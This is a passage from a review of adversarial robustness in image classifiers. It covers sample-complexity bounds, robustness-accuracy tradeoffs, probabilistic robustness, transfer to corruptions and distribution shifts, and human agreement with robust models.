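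They also proved that no learning method can do much better, however much computing power it has. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any method's expected robust risk is almost 50% or more, averaged over random choices of θ. A classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well. In the proof, the attacker computes the best possible estimate of θ from the examples, subtracts it from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. A learner with only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart. The same two perturbations, one for each class, work against any learning method, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

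The result depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which every number is +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for a low robust risk. Images of handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to networks that classify them greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The rounding step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary more.

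Their other experiments fit the theory. On a collection of more than 600,000 house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 97% on its training images but only 47% on test images.

Later work mostly supports the link with data but has not produced a general rule for real images. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers and concluded that models need more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. How many more depends on the number of dimensions and the distribution of the data. Xiong and colleagues also warn that most of the theory uses simple artificial data like the normal distributions above. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data,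 using models for which a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy is easy to compute. It argues that researchers struggle to learn robust classifiers that work on new images.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

More data would not help if the most accurate classifier could not also be the most robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of only η times the label.

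If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature.

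A classifier now has to decide what to do when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Among clean inputs, this happens for about 5% of class −1, so "−1" is the right answer. Among attacked inputs, it happens for 95% of class +1, so the classifier has to answer "+1" to be robust. Since 95 is 19 times 5, each percentage point of standard risk that the classifier accepts can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

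| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

This limit holds even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with real images. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when data were plentiful.

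*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's own definition. Its example is an input of class +1 whose strong feature already has the wrong sign. After the attacker reverses the weak features too, every feature fits class −1. The objection is also reasonable for inputs whose strong feature has the right sign, because a clean input with the same mixture of features would nearly always belong to class −1. The conflict therefore depends on keeping the original label for an altered input that would probably have a different label if it occurred without an attacker.

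Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes are too far apart for this conflict to be unavoidable. In four datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels:

| Dataset | Usual budget in their tests | Closest images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
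| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The measurements exclude a handful of duplicates and extremely noisy images from the last two datasets. The distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger in every dataset.

If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand any change smaller than r by choosing the class of the nearest possible image. After such a change, a picture of a cat is still less than r from an image of a cat and more than r from every image of another class. The distance between classes in CIFAR-10 would allow r = 0.106, over three times the usual limit on the size of a change. This argument does not apply to the example by Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes are normally distributed and overlap.

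This is a good argument that the standard datasets do not force models to give up accuracy for robustness, but it does not show how to train a model that has both. The proof uses a classifier built from every possible image of each class, whereas a real model is trained on only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. The measured distances can also be misleading. For digits, they would allow changes of up to about 0.37, but smaller changes altered the true label of some digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs*.

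Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a robust accuracy of 43.5%, but robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on training images than on test images. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a model for changing its answer within the ball. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. Better training can recover some of the loss, but their best networks were still much less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images.

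### What current models achieve

The loss has become smaller since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ norm has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3% at the usual budget. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on clean images (6.4% compared with 0.5%). The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024.

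Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models have better designs, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. These are the averages:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
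| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Only two of the robust models had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison with similar designs is a better measure of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, although about half of the matches are approximate. Someone choosing a model to deploy would care more about the gap to the best ordinary model, since they don't have to use the same design.

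Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy but fails on every attacked image, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The most robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supply more than about 7% of the images. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one image in 1,300. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will rarely encounter an adversarial sign, so its designers may be tempted to give up robustness for accuracy.

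### Tolerating rare failures

The main alternative to worst-case robustness is probabilistic robustness, which tolerates a small share of harmful perturbations. Mu and Lim count a model as robust at an input if it misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the points in the ball around that input, with all points weighted equally. Robey (2024) presents this as a balance between average and worst-case performance in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

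A model can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. In the example with ten strips, errors fill at most 2% of the points within 0.05 of any input. With κ = 2%, the model therefore passes on every input, although its robust risk is 100%. It passes even on inputs inside the strips, which it gets wrong without any perturbation, because the definition does not require a correct answer on the original input. Anyone using this measure should also report clean accuracy.

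In high dimensions, a model can withstand almost all random changes and still fail under attack. Schmidt and colleagues' method can learn a classifier from one example. Randomly moving each input number up or down by 0.5 typically changes this classifier's score by about 255, but an attacker who chooses the direction of each move can lower the score by 20,300.

Probabilistic robustness may be easier to achieve. *PRBench* (2025), the first benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness, compares 13 methods and notes that adversarial training often improves it as a by-product. Testers can also estimate probabilistic robustness by sampling instead of searching for the worst perturbation. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 random points in a ball, testers can be 95% confident that it errs on less than about 1% of the ball. They would need about 3 million samples to show with the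 same confidence that it errs on less than one point in a million.

Mu and Lim criticise the measure because testers have to choose κ and justify the choice. Sampling can't prove that the true fraction is below κ, so testers also have to choose how much doubt to accept. Mu and Lim think these extra settings make the results harder to interpret.

Probabilistic robustness is appropriate when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with sensor noise, provided the random changes in the test resemble the real ones. The tolerance should depend on how often the system runs. If a camera classifies a million pictures a day and noise causes an error in one in 10,000, it will make about 100 such errors a day.

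Worst-case robustness is appropriate when an attacker can search for a harmful perturbation. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the model can try random perturbations, and if 1% of them work, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is about 63%.

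## Whether one kind of robustness brings the others

An adversarially trained model withstands more attacks of the kind used in its training. It might also do better in fog, on photographs from a new source, or against a different method of attack. The ordinary-error view implies that it should, because if attacks and random noise expose the same errors, moving those errors away from clean images should help against both. Ford and colleagues predicted this, and also predicted that training on noisy images should make a model harder to attack.

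People who treat adversarial examples as a separate security problem expect robustness to carry over less from one kind to another. Attackers adapt to a defence, so a model trained against one attack may resist only that attack and similar ones. But the security view allows for wider gains, so a failure to carry over is stronger evidence against the ordinary-error view than a success is against the security view.

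This section uses the narrow definition, although some of the attacks limit the change by something other than a norm.

### Noise, blur and fog

The ordinary-error view is most accurate for random noise. If the boundary near an image is roughly flat and the nearest error moves from 0.1 to 0.2 away, the error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 falls from about 16% to 2.3%. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, explains that greater robustness to ℓ2 perturbations provably increases robustness to random noise. The view also predicts the reverse, and Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images did make networks moderately harder to attack. The main exception is again the adversarially trained digit network. In pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels completely, it classified 27.5% of digits correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network.

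Other corruptions give a more complicated picture. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain it by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, as fog does, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like grain. Yin and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, and averaged the accuracy over five levels of severity:

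| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Grainy, as in low light | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Seen through frosted glass | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Changed in brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Foggy | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| All corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with grain and frosted glass, which mostly affect fine detail, but it reduced accuracy in fog. The loss of clean accuracy explains only part of that reduction, because fog lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 6.3 points from its clean level and the adversarially trained network's by 14.6. For brightness, the loss of clean accuracy explains the whole gap between the two networks.

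Accuracy fell further at the highest severity. Ford and colleagues measured a drop from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest fog, and from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe change in contrast. Some publications report the contrast figures as a result for fog.

Adversarial training improved overall performance by one measure but worsened it by another. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but its ImageNet-C score was 108, compared with 100 for the ordinary network, and lower scores are better. The ImageNet-C score compares error rates as ratios. The ordinary network made few mistakes in fog, so the adversarially trained network's extra mistakes there made its error rate about 2.7 times as high.

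To test their explanation, Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time and always with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The normally trained network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noisy images each made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Both methods apparently teach a network to ignore fine patterns and rely on broad ones, which fog disrupts.

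That can't be the whole explanation, because training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog would otherwise have helped in fog. Instead, it lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that broad patterns are harder for networks to learn to ignore because they make up most of a natural image.

They got better results from AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations. It raised average accuracy on the corruptions to 86%, helped with all but one of them, and left clean accuracy at 96.9%.

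The results for noise favour the ordinary-error view, but the results for fog count against its broader form. A model can make fewer errors close to clean images and more errors in fog, so the two kinds of error do not always increase or decrease together.

### New photographs

Computer-made fog is still an artificial test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including several collections of unaltered photographs and video frames. They first had to separate robustness from accuracy, because models that do better on the standard test set usually do better on new photographs too. They fitted a curve to the results of ordinary models and measured how far each model lies above it:

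ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new images, and β gives the accuracy on the new images expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues call ρ effective robustness.

A method with a positive ρ can still make a network less accurate on new photographs. Suppose ordinary models that score 70% on the standard test score 58% on new photographs, and an adversarially trained model scores 70% and 61%. Its ρ is 3 points. But if the same network scores 76% and 64% after ordinary training, adversarial training has lowered its accuracy on the new photographs by 3 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this change in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

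On ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs, effective robustness was almost uncorrelated with resistance to attacks (−0.05) and only weakly correlated with resistance to artificial corruptions (0.24).

Adversarially trained models did better on video. Taori and colleagues scored a model on the worst of about twenty neighbouring frames in each clip that look alike to people, which makes the test rather like an attack with small natural changes. Adversarial training made the answers more consistent from frame to frame, and effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one collection of clips and 4.9 on another. But ordinary models still got more of the worst frames right, so relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 models.

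The clearest gain was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7. This fits the frequency explanation, since a painting of a dog keeps the dog's shape but changes its texture.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R and found that, contrary to earlier claims, gains on artificial tests can carry over to real-world changes. Some methods consistently helped when texture or local image statistics changed, but not when the photographs came from different places, and no method helped with every kind of change. The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest, because Taori and colleagues also found gains on particular collections.

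Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, studied whether resistance to attacks survives when the images change. They trained robust models on several kinds of image and attacked them on a kind the models had not seen. Both tested and certified robustness carried over, and how well they did was only weakly related to how similar the new images looked. A model can therefore keep its protection against small perturbations on new images without being unusually accurate on them.

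*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a reason for such mixed results. Suppose most training photographs of waterbirds show water in the background. A classifier can use the bird, which always indicates the right label, or the background, which usually does. In their theory, perturbing the training data can push the classifier towards whichever feature separates the classes more clearly. If that feature is the background, the classifier gets worse on waterbirds photographed over land. With ℓ∞ perturbations and only a moderate link between bird and background, training on perturbed data often helped instead. Wang and colleagues tested this only on linear classifiers and artificial data, but it would explain why the same training method helps on one dataset and hurts on another.

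### Other norms and unseen attacks

Robustness under one norm doesn't guarantee robustness under another, because the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 each allow changes that the other forbids. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single one of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

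In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how much robustness to one kind of attack carries over to others. They adversarially trained 48 models, mostly to compare defences on 100 ImageNet classes, and built a test from six attacks that defenders are not supposed to train against. One attack uses the ℓ1 norm. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a rippling texture, and the attacker searches for the most harmful version of each change. A model scores 100 against an attack if it does as well as the best models trained on that attack.

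| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average over six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best of six budgets | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues found that training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 tripled the score on unseen attacks, so some of the protection carried over. But when they raised the budget to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the ℓ2 score fell by nearly 14 and the unseen-attack score by 5. Anyone testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have thought the model had improved.

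ℓ2 training carried over better, with large gains against every unseen attack except fog, the same weak point that Yin and colleagues found. Training against both norms at once took twice as much computation and raised the unseen-attack score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Models trained on one of the six attacks scored above 80 against that attack, so half-protection was the best that training on other attacks achieved.

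*Not So Robust After All* (2023) found similarly mixed results. Its adversarially trained models remained vulnerable to some attacks they had not been trained on, but ℓ1 attacks lowered their accuracy only slightly.

Average accuracy across attacks can also overstate how robust a defence is, because an attacker can choose whichever method works best. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises an earlier benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Against the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, though this result depends heavily on the maximum attack strength used. Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, using several norms, found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

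This evidence favours the security view. Robustness gains extend beyond the attack used in training, but unevenly, and an attacker can look for the weaknesses that remain.

### Scale, more data and large models

Training on more data was the only approach Taori and colleagues found to help across several collections of new photographs, and the gains were small. In the best case, a model trained on 300 million extra images reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same images did slightly worse than its standard accuracy predicted, so more data alone evidently isn't enough.

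Extra training data helps even less against attacks. Kang and colleagues tested a large network before and after its developers added about a billion training images. Its clean accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.1% and its score on unseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0, but its score on ℓ∞ attacks rose only from 2.5 to 3.0. AugMix, which randomly mixes simple image transformations, helped more against unseen attacks. It raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy.

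The pattern holds for newer models. The CLIP model described earlier did far better on ImageNet-A than early networks, but a gradient attack still defeated it completely. Defenders of the ordinary-error view can reply that this improvement was too small, since their formula implies that a model must make almost no errors on noisy images to resist adversarial attacks.

Adversarial training does not reliably help large models with natural variation either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, on classifying images, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. On difficult natural inputs, a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Some of that gap may be the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes, but if robustness were a single quality, one would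 expect the attack-resistant version to do better.

### Whether robust models classify as people do

If models are vulnerable because they use patterns that people do not notice, a model that resists attacks might classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers:

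1. They took two of the classifiers and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. They searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one classifier confidently called a lion and the other a race car.
3. They kept the three most divisive pictures for each of the 6 pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, which made 1,008.
4. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each person judged 168 pictures, and ten people judged each picture.

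The table gives how often each predictor matched an individual person's choice:

| Predictor | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to divide two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | All | 67.3% on average |
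| Another individual person | All | 81.3% on average |

The four classifiers stayed near 50% on their own pictures even when all ten people agreed, and even when people said they were certain.

The first row is weaker evidence against the four classifiers than it looks, because their average had to be 50% however good or bad they were. The two classifiers behind each picture gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them. Even two excellent models that each made occasional mistakes would average 50% on pictures selected to catch those mistakes.

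The row does show that none of the four classifiers stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. With one classifier that high, the other three would have had to average about 38% to keep the overall figure at 50%. The results for real people showed no such gap.

The 17 further models give a fairer comparison, because nobody used them to make the pictures. Each matched between 60.7% and 73.2% of choices. Guessing would match 50%, and the models' average was a little more than halfway from there to the rate at which two people agree. These figures may still understate how well the models do on ordinary photographs, because the pictures came from a search for weaknesses in robust models, and similar models may share those weaknesses.

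Across the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a model's agreement with people and its size, clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. With so few models, though, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

Other research has found that robust models resemble human vision more closely than ordinary models do. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes, in which people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. They also cite studies in which images designed to change a robust network's responses changed people's judgements, or the activity of neurons in monkeys. In one of these studies, robust networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks did.

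These findings are compatible with the new ones, because a model can match people better than its predecessors did and still differ greatly from them. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust models, so their experiment can't show whether ordinary models would have done worse. They attribute the remaining gap to adversarial training, which constrains a model's answers only within a small distance of natural images and gives no direct guidance about where the boundary between lions and race cars should lie further out. This favours the view that gains stay close to what a model was trained for, but only weakly, because the ordinary-error view implies no firm prediction about strange generated pictures.

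### An experiment to separate the two views

Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in several ways, including clean accuracy. A better-controlled experiment would train many copies of one network on the same photographs, with some copies trained normally and others trained on noisy images, varied transformations or attacks under different norms. Researchers would then compare copies that had the same clean accuracy and the same error rate in noise.

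If the ordinary-error view is right, the nearest errors should be about equally far away in all of these copies, however they were trained. If the adversarially trained copies resisted attacks much better than the others, their robustness would have to come from something that errors in noise do not measure. Ford and colleagues' results hint at this, since the errors of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were further away than the formula predicted. Attacks would have to be designed separately for each copy, because a weak attack could produce the same difference.

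The security view needs a different test, in which researchers stop changing the trained copies and then invite attackers who had no part in the training to invent new methods. People would check that the altered pictures kept their true labels. If the copies with the fewest errors on noisy pictures also made the fewest errors under the worst of the new attacks, it would be harder to justify treating security as a separate problem. If the copies' ranking changed with every new method, a defender could not infer security from any of the existing tests.
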